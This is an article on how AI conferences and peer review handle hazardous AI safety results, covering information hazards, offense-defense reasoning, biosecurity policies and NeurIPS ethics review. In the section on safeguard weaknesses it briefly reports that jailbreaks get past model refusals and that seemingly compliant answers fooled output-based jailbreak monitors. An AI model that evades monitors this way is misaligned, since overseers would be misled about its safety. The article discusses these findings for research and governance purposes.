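# Scientific conferences and peer review when some AI safety research cannot be published openly

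## Scientific meetings and the reasons to withhold AI safety results

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems fail, how people could misuse them, and how developers can prevent both. Most of it is published in papers that anyone can read. But some results are useful to attackers as well as defenders, such as a detailed account of how a model helped testers towards a biological weapon, or of how to get past a model's refusals. Yet if nobody outside the laboratory can examine a safety result, everyone else has little reason to rely on it. Authors, conference organisers and governments deal with this conflict through restricted publication, which means withholding part of a result, delaying it, or showing it only to approved readers.

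### What a conference does for a science

A scientific conference is a regular meeting where researchers present new work that other researchers have reviewed beforehand. The talks and the proceedings (the published collection of papers) spread the work. Acceptance gives the authors credit, which helps when they apply for jobs and grants. Once the paper is public, anyone can try to repeat the result and report if it fails.

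In *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) give a similar list for AI conferences: peer-reviewed exchange, dissemination and recognition, community building, and inclusion. They do not list correction separately. In the same year, other researchers proposed that machine learning conferences open a track for refutations and critiques, which suggests that correction still happens mostly outside the programme, when other groups rerun the code. Correction also suffers first when authors withhold details, because readers cannot repeat the work described in a redacted paper.

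AI differs from most sciences in that its first-tier venues include conferences, not just journals. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2025) attributes this to how fast the field moves, and says that conference papers carry weight comparable to papers in many prestigious journals. Machine learning does have journals, which accept papers all year round, but they also use conferences to reach an audience. In December, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems will present 88 papers that three journals had already accepted, 64 of them from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (NeurIPS, 2026).

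The size of these meetings limits what their organisers can do for any one paper. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). CVPR, the main computer vision conference, received 16,092 submissions in 2026 and accepted 4,089, according to the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026). Reviewers are volunteers and are hard to find. NeurIPS (2026) invited 1,021 people to judge this year's workshop proposals, a much smaller task, and recruited 353. Organisers who wanted specially vetted reviewers for hazardous papers would draw on the same pool.

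### An ordinary submission, from deadline to proceedings

The NeurIPS rules for 2026 show the usual submission process. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) set deadlines of 4 May for abstracts and 6 May for full papers. Authors submit through OpenReview, an online reviewing platform. In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) allows nine pages of main text, plus references, appendices and a compulsory checklist on matters such as reproducibility and social impact. Authors may add code and data in a separate file. Review is double-blind, which means that authors must remove their names and anything else that would identify them, and they do not learn who the reviewers are.

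Reviewers declare their conflicts of interest, bid for the papers they want to read, and write their assessments. An area chair, a more senior researcher responsible for a batch of papers, leads the discussion and sums it up. Authors then see the reviews and may answer each one in up to 10,000 characters, but may not revise the paper during this period. The reviewers and the area chair finish the discussion among themselves. Authors learned the outcome on 24 September, twenty weeks after the deadline.

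Any reviewer or area chair who suspects that a submission breaches the conference's code of ethics can flag it, and a separate committee then comments on it. The committee cannot reject a paper, but in extreme cases the program chairs, who run the overall selection, can reject one on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality.

Once a paper is accepted, its authors prepare a final version and a short summary for the general public. At least one of them must present the work in person, and the organisers may revoke the paper's acceptance if none does. The NeurIPS (2026) calendar lists the main conference in Sydney on 8 to 10 December, with further sites in Atlanta and Paris. The organisers also publish the reviews and discussion of every accepted paper, without the reviewers' names.

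This process already has a confidential phase. Reviewers may not discuss a submission with outsiders, take ideas from it, pass on its code or paste it into a language model that the organisers have not approved. These rules exist to protect authors from having their work stolen or leaked, and they depend on the good faith of a very large number of people. They do little for authors who worry about publication itself, because if a paper is accepted, everything goes on a public website when the confidential phase ends.

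A paper is often public before a conference begins to review it, because its authors have posted a preprint, a version put on an open server without waiting for review. NeurIPS permits preprints that carry the authors' names, so that authors can establish the date of their discovery and others can use it promptly, and tells reviewers not to search for them. Authors have a strong incentive to post early. The conference opens in Sydney seven months after the submission deadline, and Chen and colleagues estimate that an AI result is often useful for less than seven months, so many papers are out of date when their authors present them. Any check that a conference carries out on submissions in May comes too late to restrict a paper that its authors posted in April.

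### Dual-use research and information hazards

Dual-use research is research whose results can serve both good and harmful purposes. The term is most developed in biology. According to BioSpectrum India's *Global guidance framework for responsible use of life sciences* (2022), the World Health Organization's 2022 framework for the life sciences applies it to work that has a clear benefit but that someone could also misuse to harm people, animals, agriculture or the environment. The idea also applies outside biology, and WHO's *Ensuring responsible use of life sciences research* names engineering and information technology among the fields whose products could endanger public health.

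An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept, and his *Information Hazards* (2011) also includes risks from true information that has not yet spread but might. A false recipe for a toxin may cause trouble, but it is not an information hazard in this sense, because the danger has to come from the information being correct. Good peer review can therefore make a dangerous paper more dangerous by confirming that the method works and helping the authors explain it clearly.

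"Dual-use" describes a piece of research, and almost any powerful technique qualifies, whereas "information hazard" describes the harm that could follow if particular information reached particular people, which depends heavily on how detailed the information is. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) arranges what researchers could release on a scale from the bare idea through a concept paper, pseudocode (an outline of a program in ordinary words), a detailed paper, training data, trained models and source code to a finished product. The further along the scale authors publish, the less skill a malicious reader needs. Even the bare idea carries some risk, because someone may learn from it that the thing is worth trying. Still, authors have many options between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

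### Which AI safety results raise the problem

The clearest case for withholding results is dangerous capability testing, in which laboratories and government institutes examine whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The score may be harmless to publish, but the test questions, the techniques that drew out the model's best performance and the transcripts of successful runs may not be. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) use the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. When the model appeared in April 2026, Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute and a centre at the Alan Turing Institute published their own evaluations. But key sections of the risk assessment remain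 redacted, and much of the capability testing relies on Anthropic's internal methods, so outsiders cannot reproduce the results that bear on safety. Vishwarupe and colleagues chose this case because they know of no developer that currently discloses more.

Weaknesses in safeguards raise a similar difficulty. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add filters that check the output; a jailbreak is an input that gets past these defences. In 2025 Alexander Panfilov and colleagues showed that advanced models can answer a harmful request in a way that only seems to comply, and that such answers fooled every output-based jailbreak monitor they tested. They published this openly, and evaluators needed to know it because it means some reported jailbreak scores are wrong. Collections of working jailbreaks, by contrast, tend to be withheld. Vishwarupe and colleagues observe that when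 a developer announces that its model refuses 99% of jailbreak attempts, it typically doesn't publish the attempts. This protects the model, but readers can't judge whether the attempts were any good.

Some safety methods make models more capable as well as safer. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it to make models behave as people want, but it also makes them better at following instructions of every kind. Developers still claim safety gains from the method, such as a large fall in toxic output, but as of 2026 they almost never release the reward model (the component that scores answers during training) or the rest of the training pipeline, according to Vishwarupe and colleagues. Developers have a commercial reason for withholding these as well as a safety one, because a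 good training pipeline is very valuable to a competitor, and outsiders cannot tell which motive weighed more.

Model security covers the ways an attacker could steal a model, tamper with it or extract information from it, and researchers publish a good deal about it. The Computer Vision Foundation lists a paper on membership inference by two University of Virginia researchers among the award candidates at CVPR 2026. Membership inference is an attack that determines whether a particular item was in a model's training data. Their version targets image generators and needs only the access that an ordinary user has. Publishing this work openly is easy to defend because the weakness affects a whole class of models and many separate teams have to guard against it. But a description of how one laboratory protects the files that contain its most powerful model would be useful to few readers besides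 an intruder.

### The range of restrictions

Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, recommends treating openness as a spectrum. Its overview, which is undated but comes from the early years of this debate in machine learning, lists several ways to vary the timing of release. Authors can wait until protective measures are in place, release weaker versions of a system before stronger ones, set a date in advance, or wait for an event that changes the case for release, such as news that another group is close to the same result. They can also limit the audience, for example by asking readers to apply for access. Partnership on AI does not expect such measures to prevent misuse permanently in most cases, but they make misuse harder and delay it.

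The table sets out the main options, beginning with those that authors can adopt alone and ending with those that the state imposes.

| Restriction | What other researchers receive | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing; the authors never write the result up | The authors |
| Embargo | The full result, after an agreed delay | The authors, often with those who must fix the problem |
| Redaction | The paper without certain details | The authors, their employer or an editor |
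| Gated access | The paper; data or methods only for applicants who pass a check | Whoever holds the material |
| Confidential review | The paper, and the word of approved reviewers who saw the rest | The conference or journal |
| Closed meeting | A talk and a discussion, for approved participants only | The organisers |
| Pre-publication review | Whatever an outside authority clears | The authority, under a contract or a law |
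| Legal secrecy | Nothing, until officials release it | The state |

Outsiders learn equally little in the top and bottom rows, but the two cases differ in who can undo the decision. An author who kept quiet can publish later, whereas under the American "born secret" doctrine for nuclear weapons, information is classified from the moment it exists and stays classified unless officials formally decide otherwise. When an author keeps quiet, nobody else knows that a decision was made, so nobody else can question it.

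### What exists in 2026

Most of the field's published work appears at open conferences, whose rules only partly address the problem. Under the NeurIPS code of ethics, authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only under safeguards, such as conditions that users must accept, and should follow established disclosure procedures when they expose a security flaw. They should also include enough information with every submission for others to reproduce the results. An author with a hazardous result may be unable to follow the rules on safeguards and disclosure while also providing that information. The organisers accept a written justification for unshared code or data, and they tell reviewers that a "no" on the checklist is typically not a reason to reject a paper. But authors have no way to show the missing material to someone qualified and have that count in the decision.

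NeurIPS accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals for workshops alongside its 2026 main programme, and many of these workshops issue their own calls for papers. Other workshops in the field are by invitation only, so the organisers choose who hears the results.

Laboratories make most of the decisions about their own sensitive findings, including how long to delay publishing them. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that twelve leading AI companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Anthropic has committed to publishing risk reports with as few redactions as possible and giving external reviewers a private version. OpenAI describes its tests in documents that accompany each model and uses outside evaluators, including government institutes in Britain and the United States. These practices follow no common standard. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers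 on what they disclose, gave an average of 40 out of 100, and no major developer adequately reported how far its test questions overlapped with its training data. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that the most consequential safety claims are often the least reproducible. This conclusion is partly their own judgement, and they are campaigning for stricter rules, but the index comes from a separate group.

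A conference with restricted proceedings would accept papers whose full evidence only approved people could read. NeurIPS does not do this and could not quickly start. Vishwarupe and colleagues want it to sort safety claims into public, controlled and restricted tiers, but they concede that it lacks the secure infrastructure and the legal agreements needed to review hazardous material in confidence. They point out that medical ethics boards and reviewers of classified research have long examined evidence that the public cannot see, and they describe using such review at a scientific conference as the new part of their plan. They therefore evidently knew of no large machine learning conference that worked this way in May 2026. There could still be a small AI safety meeting that circulates papers only among its participants, since it might leave very little public trace.

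## Deciding which results are too risky to publish

Screening means checking a submission for hazardous content, separately from judging its scientific quality. A conference that screens papers has to tell its screeners what to look for. Much of the thinking on this comes from outside machine learning, especially from biology, where the US government has had rules on dual-use research since 2012.

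### Bostrom's typology

Bostrom classifies information hazards partly by how the harmful information travels. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all a well-prepared reader needs to cause harm. An attention hazard arises when a publication draws attention to facts that are already public. An adversary has to search among countless ways to do harm for ones that would work, and a paper that picks out the most serious weaknesses greatly shortens that search. Bostrom's other modes are template hazards (people imitate a bad example), signalling hazards (the act of communicating reveals something about the sender) and evocation hazards (a vivid presentation sets off harmful mental states). These three will seldom decide whether a technical paper should be published.

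The mode affects which restriction could work. Redaction deals well with a data hazard but does little about an idea hazard, since the abstract usually still conveys the idea. It may make an attention hazard worse. Bostrom warns that a clumsy attempt to suppress an idea can convince an adversary that the idea is valuable, citing *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A conference that publicly labels a paper as restricted runs the same risk.

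Bostrom also classifies hazards by the harm they do. Most misuse of AI safety research would fall under what he calls enemy hazard, where an opponent becomes stronger by obtaining information. But his typology is much wider than a screener needs. It includes harms that are no reason for a scientific conference to treat a result as dangerous, such as spoilers and intellectual property hazard, the risk that a rival firm obtains a company's secrets.

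Bostrom's typology of information hazards does not determine whether a particular paper is too risky to publish. He does not try to estimate how common or serious each hazard is, or to weigh the harms of knowledge against its benefits.

### How publication helps attackers and defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) is the most detailed attempt to assess whether publishing a piece of AI research will, on balance, increase or reduce its misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out the other benefits of publication, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so a paper could fail their test and still be worth publishing.

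The main factor on the attackers' side is whether they would get the knowledge even if it weren't published, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Attackers might discover it independently and then share it among themselves. If they would probably get it anyway, publication adds little harm.

The other factor is whether attackers could use what they read. They have to notice the paper and understand it. The paper may contain everything they need, or it may be useless without a large investment in equipment and further expertise. Defensive knowledge may also help attackers, because someone who knows how a detection system works can evade it more easily.

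Publication therefore helps people of middling ability most. Very capable attackers would have found the result themselves, and the least capable cannot apply it. Shevlane and Dafoe call the range in between the "Goldilocks zone", and its position depends on what researchers release. A scientific insight mainly helps skilled groups that had narrowly missed it. Code helps less skilled readers, who could not have written it from the paper. Trained model weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone with suitable hardware can use to run the model) help those who could not afford the training.

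Defenders gain from publication in two ways: it may give them ideas for a solution, or it may alert them to a problem. Here too it matters whether they would have known anyway. A warning about one hidden weakness among many is valuable, whereas a warning about the single obvious way to misuse a technology is redundant. What defenders can do with the warning then depends on three further factors:

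- how many additional people or organisations will work on a solution because of the publication
- whether an effective solution exists, which is less likely if the weakness lies in the basic design of the system, if nobody can detect the attack, or if the attack is powerful enough to overwhelm any defence
- how hard it is to spread the solution, which is easy when one company can change the code of its website and difficult when a large population has to replace its locks or change its habits.

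The size of the potential harm then scales the result up or down. Shevlane and Dafoe want authors to assess each possible form of release this way.

### Why software vulnerabilities are a poor guide

Computer security researchers usually publish the flaws they find, after giving the software's maker time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that this often makes people safer. A programmer can typically write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw even if researchers don't publish it.

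AI researchers borrowed this reasoning in 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a text-generating model, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI described its staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model to show that a malicious group could do the same, and one of them objected that software researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw.

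Shevlane and Dafoe deny that the lesson carries over, mainly because AI misuse tends to exploit social habits, which nobody can patch. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Automatic detection may not solve the problem, because attackers can train their systems to evade a detector. Checking telephone calls for artificial voices would also require surveillance and flag many ordinary conversations. The likely defenders also include large technology companies, whose many AI researchers would be the most likely to discover the relevant insight without publication. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws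 does.

Their examples are fake text and fake voices, but some of the safety results that cause concern in 2026 are closer to software flaws. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block a newly reported jailbreak for every user at once. It cannot do so for a model whose weights people have already downloaded, and a jailbreak that exploits a basic feature of how developers train models may have no complete fix in either case. A screener therefore has to check the factors for each weakness rather than decide whether AI as a whole resembles software.

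### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a research group finds a method for getting past the safeguards of several models. If attackers have the method and developers have no defence, the expected harm is 100 units. Developers who know about the method can build a defence that prevents 60% of that harm. Publication informs both sides, which leaves 40 units. If the group tells no one, the expected harm depends on how likely attackers are to find the method themselves.

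| Chance that attackers find the method unaided | Harm if the group publishes | Harm if the group keeps quiet | Harm if the group tells only the developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 20 | 8 |
| 60% | 40 | 60 | 24 |

If the only options are publishing and silence, the group should stay silent when the chance of independent discovery is 20% and publish when it is 60%, with the threshold at 40%. In general, publishing does less harm than silence when *p* is greater than 1 − *d*, where *p* is the chance of independent discovery and *d* is the share of the harm that defenders can prevent once they know. For a weakness that is nearly impossible to fix, with *d* at 10%, publishing does less harm only if attackers are more than 90% likely to find the weakness on their own.

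Developers may also find the method on their own. If there is a 50% chance that they do and a 60% chance that attackers do, staying silent leads to 42 units of expected harm instead of 60, and the case for publishing almost disappears. Telling only the developers does best in both rows, but this assumes that the group can reach all of them and that none leaks the method. It also prevents other scientists from checking the work.

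The hardest number to estimate is *p*, and people disagree about what should go into it. Authors often argue that withholding a result is pointless because another group will soon publish it. Partnership on AI lists news that another group is about to publish among the events that could justify a release. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude such news from the estimate. They think researchers should ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" The argument may be correct for a single author, since silence achieves little if someone else publishes next month. But if every group reasons this way, all of them publish. A conference is better placed than an author to act on the field-wide question because it sets one rule for thousands of papers.

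### Lists of dangerous subjects

Weighing all these factors for every submission would take much time and judgement. Biologists and officials have often instead used lists of organisms or kinds of experiment that need special review. The phrase "experiments of concern" goes back to the Fink report, which a committee of the US National Research Council produced in 2004. Its approach led to federal policies on dual-use research in 2012 and 2014, and the government added guidance on enhanced pandemic pathogens in 2017.

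A 2024 policy combined these strands. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025) reports that institutions had to review projects involving listed agents, toxins or experimental outcomes, and that the government encouraged researchers to remain vigilant about everything else. Critics have long complained, according to the magazine Reason (2025), that such policies failed to restrict the most dangerous experiments, in part because the federal panel set up under the 2017 guidance reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them.

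In May 2025 an executive order overrode this system by suspending federal funding for research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous. The United States Government (2026) then replaced the 2024 policy altogether with its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026. This prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if it could also have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes are:

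- making an agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine
- making an agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- increasing its stability or its ability to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a host population more susceptible
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

The United States Government describes this policy as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. In *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, Cobb (2026) likewise contrasts it with earlier frameworks built around a limited list of pathogens. But the policy still contains a list, now of outcomes instead of organisms. Wain-Hobson points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the seven outcomes already appeared in the Fink report. The larger change is the second condition, which calls for judgement about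 consequences. The official definition of those consequences includes information hazards.

Researchers must first state in writing whether a proposal meets the definitions, and a committee of at least five people at their institution helps them analyse any doubtful case. A new federal review body then advises the funding agency on research that could produce one of the outcomes. It may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers declared harmless. The government has until 18 October 2026 to set up this body, and agencies have until mid-November to issue guidance. Meanwhile, projects already flagged as potentially dangerous remain on hold under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

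A machine learning conference could borrow little from these rules directly. They govern funding and only suggest that journals consider stricter review for potentially dangerous work. They do not prohibit purely computational research, including the use of AI to design new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government has designated as a concern. A list for AI safety would need its own subjects, such as tests of whether a model can help build biological weapons.

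### Graded levels

Material can be graded by what it would enable someone to do. In February 2026, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) in the journal *Science*. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping group, describes the levels in more detail. They sort newly created data on pathogens by what an AI model could learn from it. Each level from BDL-2 upwards adds to the security measures of the one below.

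| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who gets access | Security measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below; most biological data | Everyone | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Users under managed access | Access logs, alerts for unusual behaviour, download limits, risk scores, a record of the user's purpose |
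| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Users with accredited identities | Hardware keys, hidden watermarks, monitoring across institutions |
| BDL-3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and drug resistance in viruses from families likely to infect humans | Users whose specific project has been approved | Secure computing environments, decoy records, checks on typing patterns |
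| BDL-4 | How variants from families with human pandemic potential become more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural strains | Users screened in advance | Recording of where data came from, facial recognition, monitoring models trained jointly by several institutions |

The secure environments at the top two levels let approved researchers run their code on the data without taking a copy. Some of the other measures are still immature. For example, Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that watermarks are hard to preserve when someone edits the data.

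Some evidence supports the scheme's assumption about the importance of data. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, left out the genomes of viruses that infect complex organisms, and the model did poorly on tasks about human viruses. When other researchers trained it further on such viruses, it got better at predicting variants of the Covid-19 virus that escape immunity. The experiment supports controlling the data, but it also means that leaving the data out of the original training protects little if anyone can obtain it later.

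No government had adopted the levels when the proposal appeared. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework, but Bloomfield and colleagues describe the endorsement more loosely, as support for data controls to prevent harmful uses of AI. The same approach could also apply to biological AI tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a separate proposal, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity programme, to set access to each tool according to its risk.

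Levels suit AI safety papers better than lists do in one respect. A paper on jailbreaks might contain a general finding, a method and a collection of working attacks, and levels would let a conference treat each part differently, whereas a list would cover either the whole paper or none of it. But levels require someone to work out in advance what each kind of material enables, and most AI safety research has no equivalent of the Evo 2 experiments to inform that judgment.

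### Hazards that both methods miss

Two papers that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. A screener who compares each submission with the existing literature will pass a long series of papers if each adds only a small step, even if the series leads to a result that no screener would have approved. Bloomfield and colleagues face the same problem with data. They base their levels on the assumption that the most dangerous abilities require data from laboratory tests of what a virus does, but several models already predict how well a virus will thrive from genetic sequences alone. If models can learn enough from large volumes of low-level data, the scheme will need revision. They suggest that the rules should consider the quantity of data as well as its type. An equivalent rule for papers is harder to envisage. Screeners could keep a register of findings that are dangerous in combination,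 but by Bostrom's reasoning the register would be a serious attention hazard, and it would also be a prime target for theft.

Other results become dangerous later. One objection to OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 was that users could not steer its text well enough for automated propaganda, but other researchers soon built models that could take instructions such as the title of an article. Research on image generation also became useful for putting celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend judging the family of methods that a paper is likely to lead to, and not just the limitations of the paper's own method. This catches more hazards, but a screener could imagine some future misuse for almost any advance in AI. US funders can respond to later developments, because their grantees must keep reassessing a project and halt it if the danger grows. A conference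 cannot do this after it publishes a paper, because nobody can recall the paper from the open web, a point Axios makes about biological data.

Safety methods with a disputed effect on capability are even harder to judge. With reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, researchers can disagree about whether the gain in safety or the gain in capability matters more. A list of dangerous subjects would probably not include a method for making models behave well. Graded levels depend on knowing what a result enables, which is what researchers dispute here. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework also helps little, because it deals with deliberate misuse and sets aside the wider risks of a technology spreading. A safety technique that speeds up AI development in general may add to those wider risks without anyone misusing it.

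Bostrom's typology covers this problem under development hazard. He also discusses a military version, in which a country already far ahead invests in new weapons, its discoveries leak, and both sides reach more destructive technology sooner. An AI laboratory could reason the same way about a safety method that makes its models stronger. But it would also have to consider what happens if its competitors go on building powerful models without the method. No one has a way to measure that trade-off for a single paper.

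### Disagreement among experts

Even when the hazard is ordinary, qualified people may judge the same work very differently. Greene and colleagues tested this in 2021 with four student projects from iGEM, an international synthetic biology competition. One project helped a fungus evade the immune system of cockroaches, for pest control. Another engineered bacteria to produce psilocybin, a psychedelic drug, for medical research. Eighteen people with experience of assessing dual-use research and 49 students read a short packet on each project, answered questions adapted from the US government's guide, and rated the overall risk from 1 to 5.

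Between 8 and 11 experts rated each project. For some projects, their ratings covered four of the five possible scores. The experts also disagreed about what the teams should do, including whether a team needed a plan for communicating its results responsibly. When Greene and colleagues asked what percentage of current synthetic biology could be dual-use research of concern, the experts' answers ranged from 3% to 100%. The experts averaged about 46% and the students about 48%, but the experts' answers varied more, so experience evidently had not brought them to a common standard.

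The study was small, and it probably overstates how much screeners would disagree about a typical paper, because the researchers chose projects that raised enough concern to deserve a review. The experts also worked alone, whereas institutions normally use committees. Discussion might reduce disagreement within a committee, but Greene and colleagues point out that committees at different institutions could still adopt different standards. Whether a conference published a paper would then depend partly on which screeners reviewed it.

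One response is to make the criteria more objective. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends this for the new US policy, and Bloomfield and colleagues want rules that leave little room for local judgement, along with a neutral body to hear appeals. But precise criteria can only cover hazards that someone has already described. The US government's lists covered none of the four iGEM projects, so a screener who followed the lists exactly would have passed all four without review. iGEM's organisers later regarded the cockroach project as a near miss, and in 2019 they introduced new rules on gain-of-function work.

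## Screening submissions for hazardous content

Authors, then their university or company, and later conference reviewers and chairs or journal editors can each notice that a paper is dangerous before it is published. Organisers can also screen submissions with software. Machine learning conferences have published detailed figures on their screening, but the screening covers ethical problems of every kind, from biased data to missing consent, and misuse makes up a minority of the problems found.

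### What authors report about their own work

Authors know things that the paper leaves out, such as how much effort the method took and which versions failed. They also have a reason not to mention hazards, since a warning may delay the paper or get it rejected.

In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring every submission to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. The call for papers, which Ofer quoted on the forum LessWrong, warned that the conference might reject a submission on ethical grounds alone. A year later the organisers replaced the statement with a checklist, which authors still complete. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that the checklist told ethics reviewers too little to judge whether the authors had thought about the problem, so reviewers still had to read the paper. For 82% of the papers that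 two ethics reviewers assessed, at least one thought that the authors had not acknowledged the issue.

In 2023, Lucie-Aimée Kaffee and colleagues surveyed natural language processing researchers about dual use. Most were concerned that someone might misuse their work, but they took only limited steps to prevent it. Kaffee's group proposed a checklist on misuse that conferences could add to their existing ethics forms. This would help authors who have never considered the question, but it would help less with those who have considered it and want to publish anyway, or who lack the knowledge to answer. For example, an expert on jailbreaks may not know whether the chemistry in a model's answer is correct.

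### Laboratories, universities and student competitions

A company or university can screen research earlier than a conference can, ideally before anyone has written a paper. A company's staff can also examine the model, the full transcripts and the tests that the authors left out. But they may not know what other groups are about to publish, and their employer has a reason to let a risky paper through. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that publishing helps a laboratory attract investment and talented researchers.

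University ethics boards mainly protect the people who take part in research, and a study of jailbreaks may have no human participants. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) explain in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* that NeurIPS did not require approval from such boards because access to them varies greatly between countries.

Wasil and colleagues propose that AI laboratories set up Catastrophic Risk Review Boards, with members from their safety and security teams. A laboratory would apply a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publishing a finding or sharing a model. It would keep findings in private, time-stamped repositories, which Wasil and colleagues call responsive access. The time stamps could later help researchers prove that they had a result first, which would remove one reason to publish early.

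One argument for such boards is that researchers can publish a withheld paper later but cannot take back a published one. Wasil and colleagues also argue that open publication helps the least careful developers most. Even if 90% of the groups building advanced AI are careful, the others may be the most likely to build and release powerful models, and a public paper is available to all of them. But secrecy excludes researchers who might have found flaws in the work, and a board drawn from a company's own staff can do little to reassure outsiders about the company's motives. The boards described here are still a proposal, and laboratories run different internal checks.

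Screening can start before the experiments do. In iGEM, the synthetic biology competition, student teams need permission to use organisms or parts that are not on the organisers' list of safe ones, and they report on safety again during the project. Biosafety specialists read the teams' forms before the work is presented at a large public meeting. If they find a problem early, the team can still change the experiment. These checks did not prevent a near miss with a project involving cockroaches.

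Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, recommend that AI conferences similarly require researchers to submit their project for early ethics review before they can submit the full paper. They make a good case that objections come too late once the data has been collected and the experiments run. But reviewers at a conference the size of NeurIPS would have to read more than 20,000 early submissions, plus others for projects that were never finished.

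### Ethics review at NeurIPS

Conference reviewers are usually the first people outside the authors' circle with a duty to read the paper closely. In 2020 NeurIPS appointed an ethics adviser and 22 ethics reviewers. Any ordinary reviewer could flag a paper, but the ethics reviewers assessed only flagged papers with strong technical reviews. Thirteen papers qualified. According to the conference statement reproduced in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021), the organisers rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as removing a problematic dataset. The blog's author acknowledged that the four rejections might have been legitimate, but he could not tell what criteria the organisers had used. He warned that rejecting a paper for an ethical breach can be hard to distinguish from rejecting it because people dislike its question or result.

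The next year, NeurIPS sent flagged papers to ethics reviewers regardless of their chances of acceptance, because the organisers wanted to educate authors more than to police them. They rejected only one paper on ethical grounds, and it needed changes that its authors could not realistically have made in time for the final version. All eight conditionally accepted papers eventually appeared.

The table combines figures from NeurIPS's yearly reports and fact sheets. A dash means those sources give no figure. The last column counts flags for "inappropriate potential applications and impact", the category closest to misuse.

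| Year | Submissions | Papers flagged | Papers given an ethics review | Result on ethical grounds | Flags for inappropriate applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | – | 13 | 4 rejected, 7 accepted on conditions | – |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 250 | 1 rejected, 8 accepted on conditions | 52 |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | – | 4 recommended for rejection or conditional acceptance | 47 |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | – | – | 76 |
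| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | – | – | – |
| 2025 | 21,575 | – | – | – | – |

The rows are not perfectly comparable because the totals for 2022 to 2024 include a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, while the last column covers only the main track. Luccioni and colleagues report 500 flagged papers for 2022, whereas NeurIPS (2023) reports 474. In 2021 the conference also rejected one paper from the datasets track, partly on ethical grounds.

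Reviewers flagged 5.48% of NeurIPS submissions in 2024, up from 3.77% the year before (NeurIPS, 2024). The conference had 377 ethics reviewers for the 958 flagged papers, so each reviewer would have needed to read about five papers to give every paper two ethics reviews. The pool grew to 641 ethics reviewers in 2025, but NeurIPS (2025) does not report how many papers were flagged.

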